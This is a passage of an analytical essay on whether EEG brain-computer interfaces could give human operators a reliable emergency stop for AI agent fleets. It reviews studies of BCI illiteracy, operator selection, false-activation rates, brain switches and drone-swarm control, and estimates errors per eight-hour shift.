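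Whether someone counts as BCI illiterate also depends on the decoder. On the first day of OpenBMI, one volunteer scored 61% with ordinary common spatial patterns and 84% with a version that searches several frequency bands. From the same brain activity, this person would count as illiterate with the first decoder but not the second. The Vasques benchmark, with its dozens of different winning pipelines, also suggests that the choice of decoder matters. But better decoders have not worked for everyone. The average in OpenBMI stayed between 67% and 71% with all four methods that the researchers trained on one set of trials and tested on another. Won, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can vibrotactile stimulation and tDCS help inefficient BCI users?*, note that a deep neural network tested on 54 people raised the average, but some of them still scored below 50% with two commands.

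Systems based on flickering lights have made much more progress. Gembler, Stawicki and Volosyak (2015), in *Autonomous Parameter Adjustment for SSVEP-Based BCIs with a Novel BCI Wizard*, cite failure rates of 24.5%, 13.5% and 2.3% from earlier studies. Their software chose the flicker rates and detection thresholds for each person, and all 61 volunteers then spelled a phrase with more than 85% accuracy. Because the software adapted to the users, "illiteracy" seems the wrong word for the earlier failures.

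Poor teaching could also explain BCI illiteracy. Jeunet and colleagues describe an experiment that used a standard BCI training procedure to teach people to draw circles and triangles with a pen. Participants had to discover which size and speed the computer would recognise. About 15% never did, although drawing a circle takes no unusual ability. That is close to the lower end of the usual range for BCI illiteracy, but it does not prove that the same people would fail at imagery for the same reason.

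Thompson (2018), in *Critiquing the Concept of BCI Illiteracy*, calls the concept methodologically weak and argues that it relies on a flawed assumption about users' physiology. *The Role of Values in Measurement* objects that the term makes the user responsible for a failure of the technology, which can affect how engineers approach their work. When an override operator fails, a company that believes in illiteracy will reject them, while one that blames the system will first try another decoder, another imagined movement or better instructions. The evidence favours trying those changes first, because the same person can pass or fail depending on the set-up, but it does not support promising that everyone will eventually pass.

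### What practice and personal calibration achieve

Average motor imagery accuracy in OpenBMI went from 70.1% to 72.2% with one extra day of practice, and the difference was not significant. Longer training may do more, but studies often define success generously. Angulo-Sherman and colleagues trained nine people over four sessions of 160 cursor-movement trials each, and counted a person as proficient if they exceeded 70% accuracy in at least one session. Someone whose true accuracy stayed at 65% would have about a 28% chance of passing that test by luck. A person's worst session would be a better measure for an override.

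*EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* (Roualdes, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. To enter the trial, patients had to pass a test in which a decoder distinguished imagined left-hand movement, imagined right-hand movement and relaxation with at least 70% accuracy. All seven passed, even though their questionnaire scores for imagining movement were below those of healthy people. In up to ten two-hour sessions, they then controlled a virtual hand in increasingly difficult exercises, with a median success rate above 70%.

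The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each patient and refitted the decoder every day, so it is hard to tell how much the patients' imagery improved. Each session also began with 30 minutes of setup and 15 minutes of calibration, so an agent operator following the same routine would wait 45 minutes before the override worked.

Physical stimulation may help people who start with low scores. Won and colleagues divided 44 people into three groups. During practice, one group felt vibrations on their index fingertips, timed to a phase of their own brain rhythms. Another received a weak electric current through the scalp, and the third received sham stimulation. Among the low performers, accuracy rose by 9.13% after the vibrations. The 5.13% gain after the current was not significant, and the sham group did not improve. The researchers tested people soon after the stimulation, and the gain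 might not last until an emergency weeks later.

A simpler form of personalisation is to choose which movement each person imagines. Duan and colleagues sorted 109 people by their EEG during imagined hand movements and classed 24.8% as good with both hands, 35.8% as poor with both, and 39.4% as good with only one. An override needs only one reliable command, so a person in the last group might qualify by using the better hand. The exact shares mean little, because the method always splits people into a better and a worse group for each hand, however similar they are. Duan and colleagues have not yet tested the separate training programmes they propose for each group.

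### One person on two days

A qualified operator has to perform well on every shift, and the individual results from OpenBMI show how well good scores hold up from one day to the next. Each day, the researchers trained a decoder on 100 trials and tested it on another 100 recorded a few minutes later. With common spatial patterns, 12 of the 54 people reached 90% accuracy on the first day. Even with a new decoder, only seven of those 12 did so again on the second day, and the other five scored between 81% and 89%.

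Part of this decline is regression to the mean. Anyone chosen for a high score probably had some good luck, and a true accuracy of 90% can easily produce a score of 87% over 100 trials. But luck cannot explain the largest changes. One volunteer rose from 56% to 97%, and another fell from 83% to 42%, which is below chance.

For the volunteer who fell to 42%, accuracy was 75% when the researchers pooled all of that day's trials, then repeatedly trained on most of them and tested on the rest. The two imagined movements evidently still produced different signals, but the difference had probably changed between the first 100 trials and the next. If that can happen within an hour, calibrating an override at the start of an eight-hour shift may not be enough. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* (2026) lists inconsistent performance between and within sessions among the field's unsolved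 problems.

### Hiring only the people who qualify

A supporter of the proposal could reply that an override does not have to work for everyone, because a company could test many candidates and employ the few who do well.

Suppose one candidate in five qualifies, close to the 12 in 54 who reached 90% on the first day of OpenBMI. The company would have to screen 50 people on average to fill a rota of ten. Because the number who pass varies, screening 50 candidates would yield at least ten operators only 56% of the time. For a 95% chance, the company would need to screen about 75.

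One good day is weak evidence, so the company should probably require two. Seven of the 54 people in OpenBMI reached 90% on both days, and at that rate it would take 77 candidates on average to find ten operators. Preparation and motor imagery took 84 minutes per person in that study, so testing 77 people once and retesting the 17 or so who passed would take about 130 hours. A company that runs a valuable fleet could spare that time, but it would be choosing supervisors for their brain rhythms instead of their judgement about when to stop an agent.

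The number of attempts allowed also matters. Roualdes and colleagues allowed up to three, which makes sense for a treatment that may help the patient. For an override, three attempts would pass too many people, since a candidate with a 30% chance of passing each attempt has a 66% chance of passing at least one of the three.

Bad days are harder to deal with. If each operator has a bad day on one shift in ten and works alone, the override is unreliable on one shift in ten. Putting two operators on duty together would reduce that to one in a hundred if their bad days were independent, but the rota would double to 20 people and the company would have to screen about 100 candidates. Their bad days probably wouldn't be independent, because two people on the same night shift are tired at the same hour and alarmed by the same incident. If either operator can stop the fleet, the risk of a false stop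 also rises, because the decoder could mistake either person's idle EEG for a command.

The company could instead test each operator at the start of the shift. Twenty trials would take a little over four minutes at the OpenBMI pace. If accuracy is 90% on a good day and 75% on a bad one, and passing requires at least 17 correct trials, the test would reject 13% of operators on good days and pass 23% on bad days. A longer test would be more accurate but would tire the operator, and no test at the start of the shift can detect a decline that begins later in the shift.

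Selecting operators could make an EEG channel a useful addition for a few people, particularly those who cannot easily use their hands. The company still needs a qualified substitute or a physical button whenever an operator fails the test.

### Stress, fatigue and divided attention

Most of these results come from people who had nothing else to do. The OpenBMI volunteers sat in chairs with armrests and were told to relax their muscles and move their eyes as little as possible. An operator supervising sixty agents has to read, type and talk while keeping some attention free for the imagery. In the phantom limb trial, patients could control the virtual hand freely after each training session, which Roualdes and colleagues describe as more natural but still mentally demanding because the decoder was always active. An override decoder would also be active for the whole shift. An operator could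 ignore it until it was needed, but would then have to switch abruptly from a crisis on the screen to imagining a moving hand clearly and steadily.

Fatigue probably makes this worse, though the evidence is indirect. Alpha rhythms in the OpenBMI volunteers' resting EEG grew stronger over a session of almost three and a half hours, which Lee, Kwon and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower arousal and heavier workload. Since alpha overlaps with mu, this change could also make the signals differ from those the decoder was trained on. But everyone did the three tasks in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of tiredness on motor imagery from the effect of the task itself.

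Research on sleep is inconclusive. Jeunet and colleagues cite work linking sleep, headaches, mood and room temperature to some patients' performance with other EEG-based BCIs. But in a 2009 study by Guger and colleagues, people who had slept less than eight hours did better with a speller, scoring 99.1% compared with 87% for the rest. Only 35 people answered the questionnaire, and the researchers compared several habits at once, so the difference may well be due to chance.

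Fear is the most relevant emotion for an override. Jeunet and colleagues report that people who were more afraid of being incompetent had less control over their motor rhythms, and that fear of the BCI itself affected performance. These fears arose in an experiment where mistakes had no serious consequences. An operator watching agents delete a company's records could feel much stronger fear. It might sharpen the operator's concentration, but it could also make the operator tense the jaw and neck or reach for the keyboard, which would disturb the signal.

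None of the studies cited here tested imagined commands in an emergency or a realistic simulation of one. In a suitable experiment, trained operators would supervise a simulated fleet for full shifts, with failures at unpredictable times. They would stop the agents sometimes by imagery and sometimes with a button, while sensors recorded muscle activity and heart rate. Showing a miss rate below one in ten requires 29 flawless attempts, which would take each operator at least 15 shifts at two failures per shift. If failures were more frequent, operators would soon come to expect them.

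## From accuracy per trial to errors per shift

Cued experiments measure a decoder's accuracy during the few seconds of a command. An override decoder would also run for the rest of an eight-hour shift, long enough for even a small error rate to produce many false stops.

### Detecting the idle state

BCI researchers also call self-paced systems asynchronous. *Motor Imagery Classification for Asynchronous EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, Li and Wu, 2024) divides self-paced decoding into two steps. A first program separates imagery from rest, and a second identifies the imagined movement. On four datasets, this approach beat the best earlier method by about 2%.

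The first step is hard because the brain is never inactive. *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* explains that electrodes keep recording activity when the user intends no movement, so a decoder can move the cursor erratically. This happens even with implanted electrodes, which pick up much clearer signals than EEG.

*Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a neural network separates rest from imagery. The researchers replayed recorded EEG as if it were live, giving the network the latest two seconds eight times a second. The network was right 80.6% of the time for the nine people in the IV-2a dataset and 79.7% for the four in Zhou2016. If it made errors equally often in both states, it would mistake about one in five windows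 of rest for imagery.

Operators also have thoughts that are neither rest nor commands. Liu and colleagues list inner speech, shifts of attention and reactions to sudden events as thoughts that could pass the first step. To imitate them, the researchers trained the second step on left-hand and right-hand imagery, then gave it imagined foot and tongue movements that it should have rejected. Rejecting windows with low decoder confidence would not solve the problem on IV-2a, because standard confidence measures scored about 0.50 at separating these movements from real commands, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing.

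Their own method also checks how far a window lies from the training examples and how abruptly the signal's features change from one window to the next. It scored 0.70 on IV-2a and 0.86 on Zhou2016, a clear improvement. However, tongue movements imagined on cue are much more uniform than the stray thoughts of someone at work.

### Hits, false activations and the threshold

Two numbers describe a decoder that runs continuously. The hit rate, $h$, is the share of intended stops that it detects, so it misses a share $1-h$. The false-activation rate, $f$, is the share of idle windows in which it outputs a stop.

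A threshold links the two. Suppose that the decoder gives each window a score, and that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for idle windows and on $d$ for commands. If the system stops the fleet whenever the score exceeds $c$, then

$$h = \Phi(d - c), \qquad f = \Phi(-c),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising $c$ lowers both rates. An accuracy of 71%, a typical average for two imagined hand movements, corresponds to $d \approx 1.1$. If a decoder separated commands from idleness equally well, it could detect 71% of stops with false activations in 29% of idle windows. Cutting the false activations to 5% would reduce the hits to about 30%.

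A hit rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-activation rate. *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs* notes that reported hit rates in its field depend heavily on how many false activations per minute researchers allow.

### One emergency among 7,200 windows

An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, or 7,200 windows of four seconds. Take a fairly good decoder with a hit rate of 80% and a false-activation rate of 5%. In the model above, that requires a two-choice accuracy of about 89%. If one window contains a real command, the expected number of false stops is

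$$7{,}199 \times 0.05 \approx 360,$$

or one every 80 seconds. The share of stops that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 360} \approx 0.2\%.$$

The fleet would hardly get any work done. Even the agent that reads websites overnight, which a pause would do almost no harm, should be stopped only if the probability of a real command is above about 1%. If that probability is 0.2%, the best policy would be to ignore the decoder.

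If the company tolerates one false stop in five shifts, the decoder can make at most one false activation in 36,000 windows. In the bell-curve model, that puts the threshold about four standard deviations above the idle average. The 71% decoder would then detect roughly one in 600 imagined stop commands. To keep a hit rate of 80%, the decoder would need a two-choice accuracy of about 99.3%, far above the averages for imagined movements.

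The model probably underestimates the number of false stops, because blinks, coughs and loose electrodes produce extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts. At a threshold this high, those rare events determine how many false stops occur.

### Asking for the same command again and again

A decoder that is right more often than not can become more reliable by combining several windows. The simplest way is a majority vote. If each of $n$ windows is right with probability $p = 0.71$ and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

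$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} (1-p)^k p^{\,n-k}.$$

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a bell-curve approximation gives

$$n \approx \frac{3.09^2 \, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2} \approx 45,$$

where 3.09 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 1 in 1,000 in the tail. At four seconds per window, the operator would have to imagine the command for three minutes. The exact sum requires slightly more, 49 windows.

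A sequential test is faster because it ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The system adds one point for every window classified as "stop" and subtracts one for every window classified as "idle", and decides when either side leads by $L$ points. The probability of a wrong decision is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{L}}.$$

A lead of eight gives an error rate of about 1 in 1,300, while a lead of seven is not enough to reach 1 in 1,000. The correct side's lead grows by an average of $0.71 - 0.29 = 0.42$ points per window, so the test takes about $8 / 0.42 \approx 19$ windows, or 76 seconds. A fleet that takes 12 actions a second would take about 900 more in that time. The delay varies, and about one attempt in twenty would take two and a half minutes or longer.

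In a real shift, the test would have to restart after every decision. It would make around 380 decisions in eight hours and produce a false stop every three or four shifts. When an emergency began, the count would often already be closer to "idle", which would add to the 76 seconds.

A better decoder shortens the wait. With Liu and colleagues' 80% accuracy and two-second windows, a lead of five would be enough, and the test would take about 17 seconds.

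All these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors are not. Liu and colleagues describe neighbouring windows as highly correlated because they share part of the signal and usually reflect the same mental state. Their system produces eight outputs a second, so it could collect 49 votes in six seconds, but those votes would come from only about eight seconds of EEG. Even windows that don't overlap can share a cause of error, such as a loose electrode, a drowsy operator or a hand on the mouse.

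If the errors in any two windows have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ windows are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 49 windows are worth about eight, and no number of windows is worth more than ten. The vote would then still be wrong about 7% of the time, however long the operator kept imagining. Switching between different imagined movements might help, since a fault that imitates one may not imitate the other.

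### Bits per minute

BCI researchers often summarise speed and accuracy as an information transfer rate. It takes the number of bits per attempt, $B$, from the formula used earlier for imagined words and multiplies it by the number of attempts per minute. For two equally frequent commands and a window of $T$ seconds, the rate is

$$\frac{60}{T}\left[1 + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)\right].$$

At 71% accuracy, each window supplies about 0.13 bits, so fifteen windows a minute supply about 2 bits. A person choosing between two keys once a second, with almost no mistakes, transmits nearly 60 bits a minute.

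Some people do much better with imagery. About half of the 23 untrained users mentioned in *Consumer-grade EEG devices* reached at least 20 bits per minute, but that is only a third of the rate for the two keys.

The measure is also of little use for judging safety, because it covers only the time when the user is giving commands. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system that people controlled with flickering lights and eye signals. In a spelling task, it reached 97.9 bits per minute with a false-positive rate of 1.25%. If an override had that false-positive rate in each four-second window, it would cause 90 false stops in a shift. The review recommends that researchers measure how the risk of errors builds up over hours or days of use.

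### What brain switches have achieved

A brain switch is a device that detects a single self-paced command. Mason and Birch (2000) described an early example in *A Brain-Controlled Switch for Asynchronous Control Applications*, using slow EEG changes (1–4 Hz) related to imagined movement. They reported hit rates between 38% and 81%, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 11.6%. *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface* gives a less favourable estimate, based on the curves in the 2000 paper, that the switch detected fewer than 20% of commands at a false-positive rate of 2%.

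The system in that later study was wrong in only about 0.1% of idle decisions, but it made eight decisions a second, which led to 1.2 false activations every 100 seconds, or about 350 in a shift. It detected 56.2% of commands, which were real finger presses rather than imagined ones. These results also excluded recordings with large eye movements. When the researchers tested the system on a later day and kept all the recordings, it detected 48.8% of commands and the false-positive rate rose to 0.8%.

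One of the four participants had hardly any false activations while counting the bounces of a ball on a screen, but many in the pauses between finger presses. The researchers blame the training data, which included idle periods spent counting bounces but not pauses between presses. An agent operator's training data would have to cover reading, typing, talking on the phone and reaching for coffee, and each might need its own recordings.

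Some of the reported reductions in false activations would not help an override. In the same study, the researchers added a "debounce" rule that blocks further outputs for a short time after each activation, so several false positives in a row count as one. This is useful for a cursor, but an override would already have stopped the fleet at the first activation. A long block also causes the system to miss a real command that comes soon after a false one.

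*A model-based brain switch via periodic motor imagery modulation* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the best imagery result. Users varied their motor imagery periodically, and a simulated physical system turned this pattern into a trigger. The researchers fixed an acceptable false-activation rate and then minimised the time to trigger the switch. The first version had 0.8 false activations an hour and a median triggering time of 58 seconds. Adding common spatial patterns and further optimisation reduced these figures to 0.3 an hour and an average of 21.6 seconds.

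This is a large advance. Meng and colleagues report a false-activation rate less than a tenth that of other switches driven by the user's own imagery. The rate is also close to what the sequential test predicts for a decoder with 80% accuracy. But 0.3 false activations an hour is still 2.4 per shift, twelve times the limit of one in five shifts. The fleet would also take about 260 more actions in 21.6 seconds.

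An implanted BCI shows how much the idle state matters. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports on a person whose disease destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The person's daytime decoder, applied to 86.2 hours of recordings from 17 nights, would have produced 245 unintended clicks an hour, with errors every night. A separate night mode produced no false activations in the same recordings and detected 13 of 14 deliberate attempts.

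The table converts these results to an eight-hour shift. The rows for Niazi and Xu come from the summary in *A novel paradigm for fast training data generation in asynchronous movement-based BCIs*.

| System | Signal | Hits or time to trigger | False activations | In eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niazi and others | EEG, ankle movement | 55.4% | 11.4 per minute | About 5,500 |
| Xu and others | EEG, movement | Over 80% | Under 2 per minute | Under 960 |
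| *Performance of a Self-Paced Brain Computer Interface* | EEG, finger movement | 56.2% | 1.2 per 100 seconds | About 350 |
| Meng and colleagues, first version | EEG, motor imagery | Median 58 seconds | 0.8 per hour | 6.4 |
| Meng and colleagues, improved | EEG, motor imagery | Average 21.6 seconds | 0.3 per hour | 2.4 |
| Implant, daytime decoder at night | Implanted electrodes | – | 245 clicks per hour | 1,960 |
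| Implant, night mode | Implanted electrodes | 13 of 14 | None in 86.2 hours | Probably under 0.3 |

The last entry shows how much idle time a convincing test requires. If a system has no false activations in $t$ hours, its true rate is below about $3/t$ per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 40 hours, or one in five shifts, therefore takes 120 hours without a false activation.

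Few experiments come close to that. In *Enhancing Robustness of Asynchronous EEG-Based Movement Prediction using Classifier Ensembles* (2026), the part of each trial in which a detection counted as too early lasted 3.25 seconds, so covering 120 hours would take about 133,000 trials. *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs* is closer to real use, since people controlled the system live and an experimenter recorded a false alarm whenever an arrow appeared while they were idle. But the experimenter also told them when to begin each command and counted a miss only after ten seconds, which gave the decoder about three chances per command.

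### A decoder that detected the wrong change

Counting false activations is not enough if the decoder has learned to detect something other than the command. Adeika and Osuagwu found a clear example in the KaraOne recordings. In each trial, people rested, a word or sound appeared, they got their mouths into position, and then they imagined saying it.

A decoder tested on people whose data it had never seen first distinguished rest from imagery with 98% accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from channels that did not record the brain. With only the scalp electrodes, accuracy fell to about 65%. Comparing periods closer together in time, to reduce the effect of slow drift, lowered it to 61%. That is still clearly above the 50% chance level, and above-chance accuracy on new people is rare in research on imagined speech.

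Adeika and Osuagwu then applied the same decoder to the two seconds before the imagery began. A decoder that detected imagined speech should have labelled this interval as rest.

| Part of the trial | Share labelled as imagery |
|---|---|
| Rest | 39.4% |
| Seeing the prompt and preparing | 66.3% |
| Imagining the word | 61.4% |

The decoder labelled the preparation as imagery at least as often as it did the imagery itself. The preparation scored higher than rest in all 14 people, while the imagery scored higher than the preparation in only six. It was evidently detecting a change that began when the prompt appeared, perhaps because people became more alert or started to process what they saw.

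An operator goes through that change every time a new message appears on a status panel. A decoder like this one might therefore react whenever the operator reads something, and it would still pass an ordinary test of imagery against rest. A better test would include periods when people see an alarming message, think about it and decide to do nothing. Even without such messages, the decoder labelled 39.4% of rest windows as imagery, which would mean more than 2,800 false activations in a shift.

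### Designs that change the sums

Requiring several detections in a row can reduce false stops. *Brain-switches for asynchronous brain–computer interfaces*, a systematic review, describes a two-step approach that starts with a brain switch, which makes a stray signal less likely to produce a command. If errors are independent, requiring $k$ steps changes the hit rate from $h$ to $h^k$ and the false activation rate from $f$ to $f^k$. The table starts from the decoder with 80% hits and 5% false activations.

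| Steps | False stops per shift | Missed stops | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 20% | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 18 | 36% | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 0.9 | 49% | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 0.05 | 59% | 16 seconds |

Requiring four steps brings false stops well below one in five shifts, but the override then misses most real commands, and even the lowest safety level allows it to miss only one in ten. An operator who repeats the four-step command would succeed at least once in five attempts about 93% of the time, but this could take up to 80 seconds. If the steps use different commands, such as an imagined fist followed by an imagined foot movement, a single disturbance is less likely to trigger a false stop, but the operator has to remember the sequence in an emergency.

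The first step can be a deliberate blink signal instead of imagery. In *A flexible speller based on time-space frequency conversion SSVEP stimulation paradigm*, seven people activated a flickering keyboard by blinking several times, and the system distinguished this from normal behaviour with an average accuracy of 94.6%. If it missed 5.4% of these signals, adding this step to a decoder with an 80% hit rate would raise missed stops from 20% to about 24%. That is a small increase, but an operator who can blink on purpose can usually also press a key.

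A system can also block the BCI until the user's brain activity indicates readiness. *Freeze the BCI until the user is ready* (2011) describes a pilot study of such an "inhibitor". One participant's hits with imagined movements rose from 12 to 14 out of 30, but false positives also rose, from 2 to 6. Another participant's hits rose from 14 to 18, and false positives fell from 18 to 15. The wait was about 1.3 seconds for both. But an operator in a crisis might never reach the calm state that such a system requires, and the override would stay blocked.

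*Associative cued asynchronous BCI induces cortical plasticity* reports significantly fewer false positives per minute in the laboratory when the detector ran only during the intervals when stroke patients were told to move. For an agent fleet, an automatic alert could switch on the decoder for a minute. With six alerts in a shift, the decoder would run for 90 windows instead of 7,200, and the expected number of false stops would fall from 360 to 4.5. However, the operator could not stop anything that the alert system had missed, and a human override matters most in those cases.

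*Interaction Bandwidths of Non-Invasive BCI for Interactive AI* suggests the opposite arrangement, a "dead man's switch" that would stop the system when a mental state ends. In a small trial with a four-electrode headband, the decoder's accuracy peaked at 84% while the user's eyes were closed. With open eyes it averaged 47%, no better than guessing. The operator would have to maintain the mental state all day with their eyes shut, so they could not watch the agents. If the decoder missed the state in 16% of four-second windows, it would stop the fleet more than 1,100 times per shift.

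The most practical change may be to make each stop less drastic. An imagined command could pause only work that can resume without loss, and the agents could continue after a minute unless the operator confirmed the stop with a mouse. A decoder with 360 false activations in an eight-hour shift would still pause this work for six hours, but at the 0.3 an hour that Meng and colleagues achieved, the fleet would lose only about two and a half minutes. The pause would come about 20 seconds late in either case, and it would not cover payments, deletions or any half-finished transaction that is unsafe to interrupt.

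## From drone swarms to software agents: where the comparison fails

People have moved groups of robots using EEG, with decoders no better than the ones described so far. This worked because a group of robots is unusually easy to control through a slow, unreliable channel, so it doesn't show that the same approach would work for a fleet of software agents.

### Imagined commands for a drone swarm

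In the 2020 experiment by Lee and colleagues, five volunteers tried all three kinds of imagery. The decoder was right in 51.1% of trials when they imagined movements that stood for left, right, up and down, 53.2% when they pictured three formations (gathering, spreading out and splitting in two), and 41.9% when they imagined the words "go", "stop", "follow me" and "return".

By the information formula used earlier, these results correspond to about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10 bits per trial. Even with perfectly efficient coding, the speech decoder would need about ten trials to convey the one bit in "stop everything". If it were equally accurate on all four words, it would miss 58% of stop commands. The test was also cued and offline, with no idle option, so a real override would be harder.

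The volunteer who scored highest on motor imagery (63.8%) scored lowest on visual imagery (42.1%), while the one who scored lowest on motor imagery (39.1%) scored highest on visual imagery (59.8%). With only five people, this could easily be a coincidence. If it isn't, a company would have to try several kinds of imagery with each operator before settling on one.

An earlier study by Jeong and colleagues was less successful. Seven people who had never used a BCI watched fifty simulated drones and then pictured one of four formations, including hovering. Accuracy averaged 36.7% and ranged from 28.4% to 41.3%. A decoder guessing at random over 200 trials would reach the lowest score about one time in seven.

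Lee, Kim and Lee (2021), from the same laboratory, reported higher figures in *DAL*. They asked eight people to say four syllables aloud ("ba", "ku", "he" and "li") and then to imagine saying them. Their network learned to reconstruct the EEG of real speech from the EEG of imagined speech. It identified 48.4% of the imagined syllables, compared with 41.0% without the spoken recordings and 33–34% for two standard decoders. But speaking aloud produces large muscle signals, so the network may have learned to detect faint versions of the same movements.

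*Subject-Independent Brain-Computer Interface for Decoding High-Level Visual Imagery Tasks* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports the most surprising result. Ten men pictured drones spreading out, gathering or hovering, and a decoder trained on nine of them correctly identified what the tenth was picturing 72% of the time. The 2020 decoder was far less accurate, even on people it had trained on. Eye movement is one possible explanation. The researchers kept all frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz, which includes the range of eye movements, and people who picture drones spreading out may move their eyes in similar ways. If the decoder relied on those movements, an eye tracker would be a better sensor than EEG.

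| Year | Imagined commands | People | Chance | Accuracy | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Four formations | 7 | 25% | 36.7% | 0.05 |
| 2020 | Four directions, by imagined movement | 5 | 25% | 51.1% | 0.23 |
| 2020 | Three formations | 5 | 33% | 53.2% | 0.12 |
| 2020 | Four words | 5 | 25% | 41.9% | 0.10 |
| 2021 | Four syllables | 8 | 25% | 48.4% | 0.18 |
| 2021 | Three formations, new person | 10 | 33% | 72% | 0.45 |

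*Towards Natural Brain-Machine Interaction using Endogenous Potentials based on Deep Neural Networks* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports 93% accuracy on a different task, identifying only whether a person was using motor, visual or speech imagery. This could be a useful first step, because a system that recognised the kind of imagery could offer all eleven commands from the 2020 experiment. But a second decoder would still have to identify the command, and at about 50% accuracy, the two steps together would be right less than half the time.

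Even the 93% is probably too high. Ahn and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best on the test data, which is a form of leakage. The three kinds of imagery also came from separate tasks with different timing, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the task.

The laboratory has since decoded imagined speech in real time. In *Toward Practical BCI* (2025), three people imagined saying "help me", "tell me", "bored" or "tired" for two seconds at a time. None of these is a swarm command, and the vocabulary still does not include "stop".

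### Interfaces that moved robots

None of those experiments used a decoded command to fly a drone. Suresh and Schwager (2016), in *Brain-Swarm Interface (BSI)*, did control robots, using a cheap consumer headset. A user guided three small wheeled robots around a rectangular course and 128 simulated robots around a campus building. Each route had one narrow stretch where the user had to draw the group together.

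Very little of this control came from imagery. The user steered by looking left, right, up or down, which produces much larger electrical signals than the brain does. The user gathered the robots by working out the Fibonacci series in their head and spread them out by relaxing. The system told these two states apart using the headset maker's own scores for engagement, meditation and excitement. This method would work very badly for an agent fleet, because an operator who was thinking hard about a problem would give a command without meaning to.

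The paper gives no error rates, though it mentions some misread eye movements. The user also found it hard to concentrate on the mental task, the eye movements and the robots all at once.

A 2016 experiment at Arizona State University also relied on a second signal. One person flew three drones with a joystick and changed the size of the group by thinking about shrinking or expanding it, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Control*.

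*A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues, 2022) describes the cleverest design. It lets a user choose any of 60 formations with only two commands, imagined left-hand and right-hand movements. The formations are triangles, squares and pentagons of two sizes in ten positions, listed in a fixed order like words in a dictionary. The swarm forms the shape in the middle of the list, and the user indicates whether the intended shape comes earlier or later.

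An ordinary search would throw away half the list after each answer, so one decoding error would ruin it. This system gives each formation $j$ a probability $w_j$ instead. If the decoder's error rate is $\varepsilon$, the system updates the probabilities after each answer:

$$w_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\, w_j & \text{if } j \text{ is on the side that the user indicated} \\ \varepsilon\, w_j & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

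It then rescales them to add up to 1, and the swarm moves to the point that now has half the probability on each side. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a first answer of "later" raises the probability of the later half from 50% to 80%. If that answer was wrong, correct answers afterwards can outweigh it.

Only the paper's first author used the complete system. In 70 trials with simulated robots, 21.8% of the inputs were wrong, but the swarm ended in the right formation 75.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% by chance. Each input took ten seconds or more, including a countdown, and the middle third of trials needed 13 to 18 inputs, so choosing one formation usually took two to three minutes.

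Canal and colleagues left out an eighth day, when the user felt a complete loss of control and 53% of inputs were wrong. This was reasonable because they wanted to test the method with a working decoder, but a test of an override would have to include that day.

In September 2026 the British startup NeuroDoctrine used an EEG headband placed over the visual cortex to fly three small drones. Nexithon Technologies' *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty* (2026) reports that calibration takes about six hours per person. NeuroDoctrine claims 98% accuracy, a delay under 300 milliseconds and more than 500 machines per operator, but it has published no test data for these figures. Even if the accuracy figure is real, there could still be many false activations. If the system mistook 2% of four-second idle windows for commands, it would produce 144 false activations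 in an eight-hour shift.

### Six premises behind the comparison

The argument from swarms to agent fleets depends on six assumptions. Most of them hold for the robots in these experiments, at least in good conditions.

| Premise | Robot swarm | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| The group has one state that a command can address | Yes, its formation | Only for "stop all" |
| The operator can see it going wrong | Yes, if the robots are in view | Often not |
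| There is time to repeat a command | Yes, if they move slowly or hover | Only if the work is slow or easy to undo |
| Stopping is safe | Usually | Depends on the task |
| The command binds the machines | Yes, while the radio link works | Only if something outside the agents enforces it |
| A brain signal adds something that a button lacks | Only for a few users | Only for a few users |

### One command for the whole group

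Suresh and Schwager's robots show why a single command can control a large swarm. Each robot is attracted to the others and repelled by them at the same time. If $a$ is the strength of the attraction and $b$ the strength of the repulsion, two robots are in balance when the gap between them, $g$, satisfies

$$\frac{a}{g^2} = \frac{b}{g^3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{b}{a}.$$

For the real robots, $b$ was always 80. Changing $a$ from 4 to 2 doubled the balanced gap from 20 to 40, so one binary choice was enough to spread out the group. The control program handled everything else, including keeping the robots from colliding. According to Fortune (2017), Panagiotis Artemiadis, who led the Arizona State work, said this kind of control could extend to "hundreds of thousands" of drones if a central controller passed on the commands. That is plausible, because the command "spread out" contains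 the same information however many drones receive it.

A fleet of software agents has no formation. One agent may be rebooking freight while another edits code, and no single number would improve the work of both. "Stop all" is the exception, because every agent can be either running or suspended. The comparison with swarms therefore works for this simplest override, as long as the company knows which agents exist. It fails for redirection, because a command like "Reroute these orders instead of cancelling them" applies to only a few agents and contains far more information than a decoder can supply.

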